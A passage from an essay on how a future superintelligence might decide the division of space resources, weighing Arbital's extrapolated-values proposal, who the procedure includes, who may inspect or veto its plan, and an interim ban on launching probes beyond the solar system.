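*Time to think about ASI constitutions* objects that it is unclear how to carry out the proposal, and that the extrapolated values could seem alien or undesirable to people today. Arbital recommends the proposal only to people who are extremely confident they can align an AI with a very complicated goal, and advises against making it the goal of anyone's first superintelligence.

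### Naming a procedure before the handover

Someone has to write an instruction before the system can decide anything. If future AI simply follows its specification, as a commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* thought possible, it won't redistribute property just because that is morally best. If the specification or treaty didn't cover space, existing property law might apply by default.

Arbital replies that people can agree on a method before they know its result. Suppose one scientist, Millikan, believes that an electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and another, Nannikan, believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither would let an AI be programmed with the other's figure, and neither would be happy with a figure in between. But both could agree to have the AI weigh the evidence, because each expects the evidence to confirm their own figure.

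This is a good reply to the claim that drafters must define a fair division themselves. It works less well for dividing galaxies than for measuring an electron's mass, because the electron has a mass whatever scientists believe, but there may be no correct division to discover. Yudkowsky accepts that some choices have to come first. He intends his proposal as a starting process for finding out what humanity wants, which might be to replace the process altogether. But the process must itself be defined exactly, since "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum".

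People may disagree about that definition as much as about galaxies. Arbital would include everyone now alive, partly because this boundary is simple and includes everybody who could object. A commenter on the Arbital page imagined rivals who wanted to include all creatures or everyone who had ever lived, or to give more weight to people with more influence today. The commenter thought none of these choices was obvious enough to end the argument. Equal weights would also take influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needed.

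The procedure must also specify who may reject the answer. In an Arbital example, ancient Greeks build such a system, look at its plan and find no glorious deaths in battle. If they may change the plan, they will impose their own values on the future, but if they may not look at it, they can't catch a mistake that would destroy them. One suggestion is to let a single person inspect the plan and send back only "proceed" or "stop". That would limit meddling, but Ana and Ben would have to accept that person's judgement without seeing the plan themselves.

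An interim rule against seizing resources before the procedure produces an answer is much easier to write than a rule for dividing them. It could forbid anyone to launch probes beyond the solar system. That would require defining a boundary, but no unit, exchange rate or list of owners. At the rate Ord calculated, a thousand years of deliberation would put only a few thousand of the 20 billion reachable galaxies out of range.
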